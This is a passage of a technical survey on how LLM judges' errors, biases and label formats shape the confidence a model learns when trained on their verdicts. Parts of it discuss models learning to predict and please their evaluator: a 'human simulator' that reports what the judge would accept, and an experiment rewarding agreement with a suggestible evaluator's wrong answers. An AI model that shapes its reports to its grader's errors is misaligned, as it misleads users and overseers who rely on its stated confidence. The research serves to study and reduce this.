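A judge's error rates may also vary with an answer's topic, length or style. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of correct answers regardless of style, but accepts 60% of wrong answers when they are fluent and only 10% when they are plain. A fluent answer with p = 0.4 then gets a confidence of 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.72, while a plain answer with p = 0.6 gets 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.58, so the answer less likely to be correct gets the higher confidence.

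Even a fluent answer to which the model assigns no chance of being correct would get a trained confidence of 0.60, still more than the plain answer. If half of a model's answers were like the fluent one and half like the plain one, ranking them by true probability would give an AUROC of 0.60, while ranking them by trained confidence would give 0.40, which is worse than chance. A stated confidence also no longer corresponds to a single probability of being correct. For example, 72% could belong to a fluent answer with a 40% chance of being correct or to a plain one with a 78% chance.

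Some answer-dependent errors do less damage. Menon and colleagues study noise that, for any given item, is equally likely to flip a "correct" label and an "incorrect" one. The flip rate can vary between items but stays below one half. Under this noise, m is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so it still shows whether an answer is more likely right than wrong. But m can rank answers in the wrong order. If the judge errs on 5% of history answers and 40% of medical ones, a history answer with p = 0.7 gets m = 0.68, while a medical answer with p = 0.9 gets m = 0.58.

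Menon and colleagues also describe a pattern of errors that preserves the ranking. The judge must err most often on answers whose p is close to 0.5 and less often as p approaches 0 or 1, and the difference between its two error rates must not grow as p rises. They think something like this is reasonable for human annotators, who make more mistakes on hard cases. The assumption is less safe for a language model that may have learned a popular myth as fact.

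In the limiting case, the judge accepts every answer saying that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, so m = 1 for those answers, whatever p is. Once the model states 100% confidence, the penalty is zero, so further training would not lower it. This can happen even if the model doesn't believe the myth, but the model has to be able to tell that the judge accepts this kind of claim.

### Which errors the model inherits

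This last condition matters for every kind of error. Write the verdict as v = c + e, where e is 1 for a false acceptance, −1 for a false rejection and 0 when the judge is right. Taking averages over all the answers that look alike to the model gives

m = p + E[e | I]

The second term is the judge's average error given what the model can detect. If the model can detect which answers the judge will misgrade, its confidence in those particular answers reflects the error. Otherwise, the error is spread evenly across the model's confidence in all the answers it can't distinguish.

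Suppose the judge searches the web, and accepts 60% of wrong answers when the search returns a misleading page but 10% when it doesn't. The answering model can't predict the search results. If half of the wrong answers of every kind meet a misleading page, the model learns from an average false acceptance rate of 35%. With r still at 0.1, an answer with p = 0.4 gets a confidence of 0.57 and one with p = 0.6 gets 0.68. The fluency example used the same 60% and 10% rates, but here the ranking is correct because the model can't predict which answers will benefit. The confidence is still too high by 17 and 8 points. Training averages in the judge errors that the model can't predict, and they cancel only where false acceptances and false rejections balance.

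The best-known experiments on this distinction concern accuracy rather than confidence. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studied what a strong student model learns from a weaker model's labels. In one experiment, the student was a linear classifier that read a large model's internal activations on science questions. The weak supervisors were classifiers of the same kind that could use only some of the activations, so the student could reproduce each of their mistakes. It largely did, and was barely more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers then randomly flipped correct labels until their error rate matched the supervisor's. A student trained on these labels was much more accurate than the labels. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student learned the supervisor's mistakes but not the flips, and was about as accurate as the original labels.

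Another of their tests made imitation trivial by writing the weak model's verdict into each prompt. The student then closed 0.2% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels, down from around 20% on the original tasks.

Random label errors do little harm to accuracy given enough data. If a judge flips 20% of labels at random, most labels are still right, and a classifier only has to pick the more likely verdict. But the same errors (a = r = 0.2) distort confidence however much data there is. An answer that is certainly correct gets 80% confidence, because such answers pass 80% of the time.

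*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an exact version for squared loss, the loss behind the Brier score. It splits the supervisor's error vector into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. The student inherits the first part in full and filters out the second. In one example, two sets of supervisors both have an average squared error of 5, but a student trained on one set has an error of 3 and a student trained on the other has an error of 6. A judge's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine how much harm its labels do, and the most accurate judge isn't always the best one to learn from. The theory covers students whose predictions are linear in the training labels, such as a linear layer on top of frozen activations, which is close to a probe. It doesn't cover fine-tuning a whole language model, which isn't linear in this way. The identity for m doesn't require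 linearity, but it describes only a student that has reached the optimum.

Real training may stop well before that. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students of weak models often improved on their supervisor early in training and learned its errors later. They began learning the errors much sooner when the errors followed an easy rule, such as flipping the labels of the longest prompts. A model should also learn an error faster when that error accounts for more of the loss. Stating p instead of m raises the average loss by (p − m)². For the judge with a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, and answers split evenly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.9, the increase is 0.0085 per answer. A myth that shifts m from 0.1 to 1 on one answer in a thousand adds only 0.0008. A short run such as ConfTuner's, with 2,000 questions, is therefore more likely to teach a judge's general leniency than its view of knuckle-cracking.

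### When the model knows more than its judge

The same mechanism can make a model doubt answers it has good reason to think correct. Suppose it replies that cracking your knuckles does nothing in particular, and p is 0.95. The judge believes the myth. On this question it rejects 90% of correct answers and accepts 90% of wrong ones, so

m = 0.9 − 0.8p = 0.14

A well-trained model would state 14%. Because a + r is greater than 1, m falls as p rises, so the better the model's evidence for its answer, the lower its best confidence. Menon and colleagues exclude such cases from their results by assumption. When a + r = 1, the verdict carries no information about the truth, and above 1, a verdict of "correct" is evidence that the answer is wrong.

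*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses an older version of this problem, which Christiano and colleagues set out in 2021. In that version, a "direct translator" model reports what it internally represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human evaluator would conclude from limited evidence. With a model judge in the evaluator's place, the translator would state p and the simulator would state m. A proper scoring rule favours the simulator except where the judge's errors cancel out, in which case both get the same penalty.

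Training might still produce the translator. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions before complicated ones. If a model already represents what is true in a usable form, reporting it might be simpler than learning a particular judge's mistakes, and training might favor the translator if those mistakes are rare or irregular. But they expect the model to learn systematic errors, because a simple rule that predicts many of them reduces the loss a great deal. An example is the rule that the judge passes fluent answers.

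An experiment by Harris and colleagues suggests that a model can keep the evaluator's leanings separate from the facts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to check one-digit sums, but also rewarded it for agreeing with a user's wrong answer, with a larger reward when the evaluator was more suggestible. For some models, each prompt described the evaluator's suggestibility. When the prompt described an evaluator that was not suggestible at all, which the models had never seen in training, these models had a false-positive rate of 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for models trained without descriptions. Their rate also rose and fell with the suggestibility described. This worked in only six of nine runs, and the models gave verdicts on sums, not confidence in their own answers. Still, the simulator is more than a theoretical worry, because a 7-billion-parameter model adjusted what it called correct to the evaluator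 described in its prompt.

### Labels from an uncertain judge

So far the judge has returned a verdict of 1 or 0. Many judges are uncertain about their verdicts, and what the answering model learns depends on how the developer turns that uncertainty into a label.

If a judge assigns a 60% probability to the verdict "correct", a hard label records only that more likely verdict, so the model learns to state 100%. A sampled label is drawn at random from the judge's probabilities, so it is "correct" in 60% of cases and the model learns 60%. A soft label uses the judge's stated probability directly as the target, t. As with LoVeC's ratings, the best confidence is the average target for answers that look alike, E[t | I], so the model learns 60% if the judge states 60%. Hard and sampled labels are special cases in which t is always 1 or 0.

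Hard labels can produce overconfidence even when the judge is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the answering model can't tell 100 answers apart. The judge is 60% sure of 80 of them and 40% sure of the other 20. Because its probabilities are accurate, 48 of the first group and 8 of the second are correct, or 56 in all. Hard labels mark the first 80 correct and the other 20 wrong, so the model learns to state 80%. Sampled labels or accurate soft labels would have taught it to state 56%. If the judge's verdicts are reduced to yes or no, this same calibrated judge has a false acceptance rate of 73%, because it accepts 32 of the 44 wrong answers.

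When verdicts are sampled, the rate of "correct" verdicts depends partly on settings that have nothing to do with the answer. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so a judge that would have returned "correct" 60% of the time returns it 69% of the time. The prompt also matters. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely judges spread their probability over the possible scores, which were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o rated single responses on RewardBench, a benchmark of human preferences, the standard deviation was 0.103 if it gave the score at once and 0.039 if it first wrote an explanation. Less uncertainty remains once the explanation is written, so a developer who samples only the final verdict after one fixed explanation gets something close to a hard label. Sampling the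 explanation as well might restore some of the spread, but Wang and colleagues always used the most likely one.

The spread that a hard label discards contains useful information. Wang and colleagues found that judging by the average score matched human preferences more often than judging by the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. For GPT-4o on RewardBench, without explanations, using the average raised accuracy from 84% to 88% and lowered the Brier score from 0.118 to 0.102. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, likewise found that scores computed from the whole distribution usually beat a single decoded score.

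Soft labels keep the spread but pass on any miscalibration in it. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models as judges and reports calibration gaps at both high and low confidence. Newer judges still have this problem. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra and other judges for a verdict and a probability for every possible label. When GPT-6 Astra picked the wrong one of two responses, it gave its choice a probability of 0.9 or more 25% to 41% of the time. For JEV, a commercial judge that returns only probabilities and no text, the range was 12% to 21%. On longer prose without a reference, every language model they tested as a judge performed close to chance but was still confident.

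How much of this false certainty the answering model learns again depends on what it can predict. Suppose a judge is right half the time and always gives its verdict a probability of 0.9. If the answering model can foresee the verdicts, perhaps because they follow style, it learns to state 90% on some answers and 10% on others, although each has a 50% chance of being correct. If it can't foresee them, and the judge accepts half of the answers, the targets average 50% and the model learns to state that for every answer, which is accurate but doesn't help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

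### A parallel with human annotators

The effects of hard and sampled labels have been measured in a similar setting, where people take the place of the judge. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers for images and sentence pairs on which annotators disagree. Developers usually keep only the majority's label. They then often correct the classifier's confidence by temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a single number chosen to fit the labels.

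In a small artificial example, temperature scaling on majority labels made a classifier more confident on points where annotators were split. In one group of points, 70% of annotators chose class 1 and 30% chose class 2, so the majority label was always class 1. After scaling, the calibration error measured against majority labels fell from 3.3 to 1.1 percentage points, but the error measured against labels drawn from individual annotators rose from 6.3 to 9.6 points.

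Tao, Luo and colleagues then fitted the same one-number correction to three kinds of label on real classifiers. These are the calibration errors against individual annotators' labels, in percentage points:

| Data and classifier | Majority label | Full spread of annotators | One random annotation per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H (small photographs), ResNet-50 | 4.29 | 1.51 | 1.45 |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs), RoBERTa-Large | 10.55 | 3.22 | 2.82 |
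| ISIC 2019 (skin lesions), EfficientNet-B4 | 18.72 | 9.76 | 10.09 |
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions), ResNet-18 | 22.25 | 5.13 | 5.07 |

Using one random annotation per item worked as well as using the full spread of annotations, to within 0.6 points, in all eight combinations of data and classifier. A single annotation contains little information about its own item, but over thousands of items the annotations average out to the right rates, just as sampled verdicts would. Majority labels were the wrong target, and more flexible corrections didn't make up for that. With majority labels, a method with a full matrix of adjustable weights had an error of 11.55 points on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa-Large, slightly worse than plain temperature scaling.

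The results for photographs and sentence pairs are the strongest, since they rest on about 50 and 100 real annotations per item. For the skin lesions, the researchers simulated the annotators from typical rates of disagreement between dermatologists. The parallel with model judges is limited because, for an ambiguous image, the model was meant to predict the spread of annotations, so a random annotation was by definition an unbiased label. Whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis does not depend on how opinions are spread. Training on sampled verdicts would teach a model how often the judge outputs "yes", which removes the extra certainty that comes from hard labels but leaves the judge's factual errors in place.

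This difference also determines whether it helps to take a majority vote over several verdicts. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) shows mathematically that a model fitted to majority votes becomes calibrated, roughly, to the chance that the majority is right. With more voters, its confidence moves further from the rate at which a single labeller would agree. If each vote is "correct" with probability 0.7, the majority verdict is "correct" 78% of the time with three votes and 90% of the time with nine.

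This sharpening helps if the voters make independent mistakes about a fact. If nine judges each err 30% of the time on correct and incorrect answers alike, their majority vote errs about 10% of the time. For an answer with p = 0.9, voting then moves m from 0.66 to 0.82, which is closer to p. Sharpening hurts if the votes all reflect the same ignorance, so that each comes out "correct" 70% of the time whether or not the claim is true. If 70% of such claims are true, training on a single sampled verdict gives the right confidence, but training on a vote of nine gives about 90%. Repeated samples from a single judge share the same gaps in knowledge, so on facts that fall in those gaps, they are probably closer to the second case.

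## Where do model judges go wrong?

When a judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, the best confidence is m = a + (1 − a − r)p, where p is the true probability that the answer is correct. What a model would learn therefore depends on two measurable rates, the share of wrong answers the judge accepts (a) and the share of correct answers it rejects (r). The slope, 1 − a − r, is the share of any difference in true probability that remains in the confidence. Many studies instead report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers a judge accepts and the share of wrong answers it rejects. The slope equals 2 × balanced accuracy − 1. A judge that guesses has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and therefore a slope of zero, so a model trained on its verdicts would learn to state the same confidence for every answer.

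The measurements below come from studies that did not train any model's confidence on the verdicts. The confidences calculated from them are predictions for a model that has learned to forecast the judge perfectly.

### Accepting wrong answers

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts had labelled the feedback from six of the models, counting it as invalid if it suggested a wrong fix or referred to code that wasn't in the program. Most of the model judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

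With r = 0.04 and a = 0.75, the formula gives m = 0.75 + 0.21p. A model that could identify invalid feedback perfectly would still state 75% confidence in it, and 96% in valid feedback. Average confidence would hardly reveal the problem, because about 92.5% of the feedback was valid and confidence would average 94%.

The same imbalance makes the judge look more reliable than it is, since its verdicts would be right 91% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback, so its overall accuracy was about 81%. A model trained on its verdicts would learn 47% confidence in feedback that is certainly invalid and 84% in feedback that is certainly valid. Overall accuracy doesn't determine which judge is better for training, because that depends on whether trusting a bad answer does more harm than doubting a good one.

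Some of this leniency comes from missing information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that was asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house and had to answer from retrieved passages. It replied that the passages didn't give enough information. This was wrong, but nothing in the careful, well-written reply showed it, and a judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

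Kumar and colleagues measured the effect of giving judges the source documents, using claims that people had checked against them. Three judges had balanced accuracies of 0.565 to 0.587 without the sources and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. The slope therefore rises from about 0.15 to about 0.57, so the trained confidences for two answers with 20% and 80% chances of being correct would differ by 9 points without the sources and 34 points with them. Using a more expensive judge made much less difference, although prices varied by a factor of 10 to 17. In one test, a judge given only the most relevant 11% of the source text found 98% as many errors as it did with the full text.

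Judges that have nothing to compare an answer with tend to be generous in other settings too. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, found this in three languages. Adding a reference answer to the prompt changed up to 85% of the verdicts, and the changes generally agreed with human judgments. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that 12 judges, rating responses to 5,000 prompts, put most of their scores near the top of the scale. A developer who converted such scores directly into confidence targets would teach a model to be highly confident in almost every answer.

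### Questions the judge cannot answer

A judge without a reference answer has to work out the answer itself, so its error rates should depend on whether it can. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Free Labels* with 160 questions written by finance professionals and 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models produced 1,200 answers. Three people graded each answer, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. Because these models had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those each judge had got right from those it had got wrong.

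The results below are for judging one answer at a time. Cohen's κ measures agreement with the human graders, and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Judge | Had the judge answered the question correctly? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | no | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
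| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | yes | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 (14B) | no | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | yes | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | no | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

A κ of 0 means the judge accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate. Then a + r = 1 and m doesn't depend on p. Phi 4 comes close to this on the questions it couldn't answer. Suppose such a judge accepts 70% of all answers about lease accounting. A model that recognises the topic would learn to state 70% for every answer on it, including those with a 30% chance of being correct and those with a 95% chance. It would be overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, and its confidence would no longer help a user tell the two groups apart.

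A human reference removes most of this weakness, and it can matter more than the choice of judge. Krumdick and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B with human references could judge better than GPT-4o without them, including when GPT-4o had written its own references. Letting a judge write its own reference is of little use on the questions where it most needs help, because the reference then contains the judge's mistake. (Judges also accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.)

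The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement was 0.69 when judges had human-written references and 0.61 when they had GPT-4o answers that people had checked. With no reference it was 0.46. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers supplied references with deliberate mistakes, lower than the 0.50 for a reference answer to an unrelated question. Judges with faulty references rejected many correct answers, so a model trained on their verdicts would learn to give such answers too little confidence. Faulty references also occur in practice. Of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with the older benchmark, 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning.

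A judge can also err by overriding the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* tested this by swapping the original reference for a different one. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was the same kind of answer as the original. The largest losses came from rejecting answers that matched the new reference.

In ordinary use, this could happen when a fact has changed since the judge's training. The judge would reject up-to-date answers even when given an up-to-date reference, and the answering model would learn low confidence on recent events. Newer judges can have this problem too. In the same test, Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points, about as many as the older GPT-4o, although a version that reasons before answering lost only 14. GPT-5 fell from 97.6% to 95.3%.

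### Rejecting good answers

Judges with good references can be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions with human ratings. Both the judge and the raters could consult official answers. The raters considered 72% of the answers correct and 28% wrong. The judge rejected 15% of those rated correct (r = 0.15, or 10.8% of all answers) and accepted 3% of those rated wrong (a = 0.03, or 0.9% of all answers). It might, for example, reject an answer that was consistent with the official one but less specific. A model trained on these verdicts would state at most 85% confidence and be underconfident in every answer with more than an 18% chance of being correct.

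Strictness is also common when judges give grades instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared five judges with human raters on nine sets of texts, seven of which used graded scales. Two judges, JEV and Perplexity's Decider, were decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted grade. The other three were inexpensive general models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. On six of the seven graded sets, JEV and all three general models gave lower grades on average than the human raters, while the Decider did so on only four.

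The gap was widest for essays by learners of English. People put 36.3% of their grades at 4 or 5 out of 5, but JEV and the general models never put more than 4.2% there. A developer who needs a yes-or-no label might count a 4 or 5 as a pass. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a study of how models rate the truth of answers, uses this cut-off for its judge's scores. Confidence trained on such labels for the essays would average about 4%, while the human grades would justify 36%.

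Part of the gap comes from how the researchers combined the human ratings. Almost half of the essay labels were averages that fell exactly between two levels, and rounding them up made every judge look about 0.23 of a level stricter. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions that weren't in the judges' criteria, though they call this explanation exploratory. It is consistent with an experiment by Kumar and colleagues in which judges listed the errors they found in a text. Stating the requirements in the prompt removed 3.59 false error reports per error-free answer, more than any of the other three inputs tested.

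But incomplete criteria don't always make a model judge strict. With one way of asking for grades, the Decider matched the human label for 51.0% of the essay grades, about as often as individual raters matched the rest of their group (51.4%).

These comparisons treat the human label as the truth, but people make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates measured this way describe agreement with the annotator, not with the correct answer. A judge that applies the written criteria exactly will look harsh beside a rater who forgives small slips. It may be impossible to say which of them is wrong about essay quality, but legal or factual questions usually have an answer to check, so a high false rejection rate there is better evidence that the judge is at fault.

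### Length, order and style

Some of a model judge's errors come from features of an answer that have nothing to do with whether it's correct. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) list several of these biases in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, a review of 134 medical studies. A judge may favour longer answers, choose whichever of two answers comes first, or overrate reasoning that is fluent but weak. According to work cited in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), some judges give good marks to answers with no content.

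The answering model has access to the length of its answer, so training would carry a judge's bias towards length into the model's confidence, just as it would a bias towards fluency. But a judge's preference for long answers isn't proof of bias, since longer answers may be more complete. Researchers have to compare equally correct answers to isolate the bias.

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested how hedging affects a model judge, using 5,120 short factual questions and answers in several languages. When two answers were equally correct and differed only in style, the judge preferred the assertive one in 1,276 of 1,280 cases. When it marked answers one at a time, its accuracy was 99.8% and hedging made no meaningful difference. A small pilot had suggested a large penalty for hedging in single answers, but the penalty mostly disappeared after the researchers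 fixed faulty templates in some of the languages.

So whether this preference is harmful can depend on how a developer collects labels. Yes-or-no verdicts on single answers would teach a model nothing about hedging, at least on easy questions like these. But a reward model trained on this judge's choices between pairs could learn to score assertive answers higher, and a method such as CONQORD would then reward high confidence in those answers. Because the judge was almost perfectly accurate, the experiment can't show what happens on questions where the judge is unsure, and style might matter more there.

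Bias towards the first or second answer works differently, because the answering model usually can't know whether its answer will come first. Suppose a judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons, and picks the better answer 90% of the time in the rest. If the order is random, the better answer wins 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78% of the time. A typical reward model would then learn a score difference of 1.3 between the two answers, instead of the 2.2 it would learn without the bias. The bias wouldn't favour either answer, but it would make good and bad answers look more alike. If the developer always put the trained model's answer first, though, the bias would raise all of that model's scores.

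Language is another feature that the answering model can see. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews a study of Indian languages in which agreement between judges and people was particularly low for Bengali and Odia. Low agreement means that the judges' verdicts carry less information about correctness, so a model trained on them would be worse at telling its good answers from its bad ones in those languages. It doesn't show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict.

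### How reliable is the judge's own confidence?

Judges' errors would be much less of a problem if their confidence showed which verdicts were doubtful. Developers could then use the judges' probabilities as soft labels or discard low-confidence verdicts. But *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges' stated confidence differed substantially from their accuracy. It tested them on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one that was subtly wrong. GPT-4o chose the correct answer 49.7% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 39 points. GPT-4.1 was right 63.1% of the time, with an error of 26 points. Qwen3-235B, the most accurate judge, was right 77.4% of the time, with an error of 12 points.

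These pairs were deliberately hard, and GPT-4o is now an old model. But Li, Miao and colleagues' results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that overconfidence persists in newer models.

On ordinary grading the errors are smaller, but the confidence isn't very informative. Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, had seven open-weight models decide whether students' science answers met a grading criterion, and compared the verdicts with human labels. They measured confidence in three ways:

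| Source of the judge's confidence | Average calibration error |
|---|---|
| The judge states a number from 1 to 10 | 0.166 |
| Agreement among five repeated verdicts | 0.229 |
| Probability of the words "yes" and "no" | 0.235 |

Simply asking for a number worked best. But 86% of the stated confidences and word probabilities were above 0.8, while average accuracy on each set of answers was only 70% to 78%. For the larger models, the AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.61 to 0.64. A developer would have had to discard 69% to 96% of the verdicts, depending on the dataset, for 90% of the remaining ones to be right.

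Repeating the question didn't expose many of the judge's mistakes. The judge gave the same verdict all five times in 89.5% of cases. More than a fifth of its final verdicts were wrong, so at least one in ten must have been both unanimous and wrong. An answering model can learn to predict errors that recur like this.

The probability a judge gives its chosen rating also varies widely between models. In *An Empirical Analysis of Uncertainty in Large Language Model Evaluations*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded this probability as several models rated the same answers from 0 to 9. It averaged 0.417 for GPT-4o and 0.953 for Llama-2-70B, a much weaker model that was rating answers from its own family. A developer who used this probability as a measure of certainty would be measuring the judge more than the answers.

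Decision models do better on yes-or-no criteria than on graded ones. In tests by Rao and Callison-Burch, JEV's calibration error was 0.056 to 0.096 on chemistry answers and health advice, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.86. The Decider's error was 0.084 on chemistry but 0.148 on health advice, where it was overconfident at both ends of the scale. On graded criteria, JEV's confidence was worse at separating its right grades from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 on six sets and no better than chance on the learner essays.

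Rao and Callison-Burch found that other models usually repeated the errors a judge made with most confidence. They took JEV's 12 most confident errors on each of the seven graded sets and compared them with the three general models' grades for the same items. The general models gave the same wrong grade in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). The expected figure was 50.3%, based on how often each model gave that grade to other items with the same criterion and human label. More expensive models from the same companies did little better, repeating 94.8% of the errors. The three general models also repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%.

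Some of these errors may not be real errors, because 62 of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters were on items where the raters disagreed. But the judges also repeated one another's errors on items where the raters were unanimous, so replacing one judge with another would often leave the answering model with the same wrong target.

### Why one correction doesn't fit every judge

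Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict probably depends on what it has to look for. A judge that sees only an answer accepts it unless it finds a flaw, while a judge that compares the answer with a reference has to find a match and may treat any missing detail as a failure. This would explain why the judges of code feedback accepted too much and the judge of legal answers rejected too much, and why a reference can do harm when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues measured precision, the share of a judge's complaints that identify a real error. Showing the judge a news article improved its precision, but adding a correct reference summary undid 82% of that improvement. A reference helped on questions with a single answer.

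How a developer turns grades into labels can matter as much as the choice of judge. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language test of whether assistants remember facts about their users, judges grade answers as correct, over-informative, incomplete or wrong. Wrong answers marked correct made up 2.6% of the errors of one judge, POLLUX, and 21.9% of the errors of another, DeepSeek-R1, so POLLUX looks much less lenient. But if a developer also counts "over-informative" as a pass, the shares become 27.3% and 33.4%, and most of the difference disappears.

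The measured error rates show how much the taught confidence can vary:

| Judge and task | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Confidence taught for a certainly wrong answer | Confidence taught for a certainly correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical judge, feedback on code | 0.75 | 0.04 | 75% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, feedback on code | 0.47 | 0.16 | 47% | 84% |
| Judge with official answers, law | 0.03 | 0.15 | 3% | 85% |

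Suppose a developer works out the correction for the typical judge of code feedback, p = (m − 0.75)/0.21, and applies it to a model trained on the legal judge's verdicts. The correction would reduce the trained confidence for a certainly correct legal answer from 85% to 48%. The opposite mistake is worse, because the legal judge's correction would raise the trained confidence for certainly invalid code feedback from 75% to 88%.

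Even for a single judge, a correction fitted on one kind of task may fail on another. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that earlier studies of judges' confidence had not tested whether such a correction works on other tasks. Measuring the error rates again for each task also takes more labels than one might expect, especially when the judge is good. In *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a judge of short answers about medical images agreed with a human annotator on 96.5% of 200 items. The seven disagreements are too few to estimate either error rate precisely.

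## Do the judge and the judged model make the same mistakes?

A judge's false acceptance rate shows how many wrong answers pass, but not which ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, of which 60 are correct, and another 100 with 40% confidence, of which 40 are correct. The judge accepts every correct answer and 30 of the 100 wrong ones. If the model can tell the two groups apart, its trained confidence depends on where those 30 fall:

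| Wrong answers the judge accepts | Trained confidence, first group (60% correct) | Trained confidence, second group (40% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 40% |
| 12 of 40 in the first group, 18 of 60 in the second | 72% | 58% |
| 28 of 40 in the first group, 2 of 60 in the second | 88% | 42% |
| 2 of 40 in the first group, 28 of 60 in the second | 62% | 68% |

In each of the last three rows, the false acceptance rate is 0.3 and confidence averages 65%. But in the third row, training hardly corrects the model's overconfidence. Users still see 88% confidence on answers that are wrong 40% of the time, and they are least likely to check these answers.

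Those rows differ in the correlation between the judge's errors and the answering model's original confidence. Researchers more often measure the error correlation φ, which describes how far two models' errors fall on the same items and ignores confidence. The two correlations can differ. If both models fail on the hardest questions, φ is high, but if the answering model already has low confidence on those questions, the judge's errors fall on answers that users distrust anyway.

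The experiments below did not train any model's confidence on a judge's verdicts. Most of them measure φ or something close to it.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions both got wrong. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

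Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face questions, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing an architecture added 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, while agreement was 13.5 points higher if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Accurate models therefore tend to share mistakes even when different companies built them. It also isn't always possible to tell from company names which models are alike. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

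To see what this does to grading, they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer only if it would have made the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate is therefore the share of the other model's wrong answers on which it also errs, multiplied by the agreement rate. If it errs on half of them, the rate is 0.5 × 60% = 30%, compared with 17% if the two models chose wrong options at random. On HELM, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. It also underrated more accurate models, because it rejects a correct answer whenever its own is wrong. (A real judge reads the proposed answer first and may realise that it is better than its own.)

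Agreement can be even higher in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that also uses the probabilities models assign to each option. They call it CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement:

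CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

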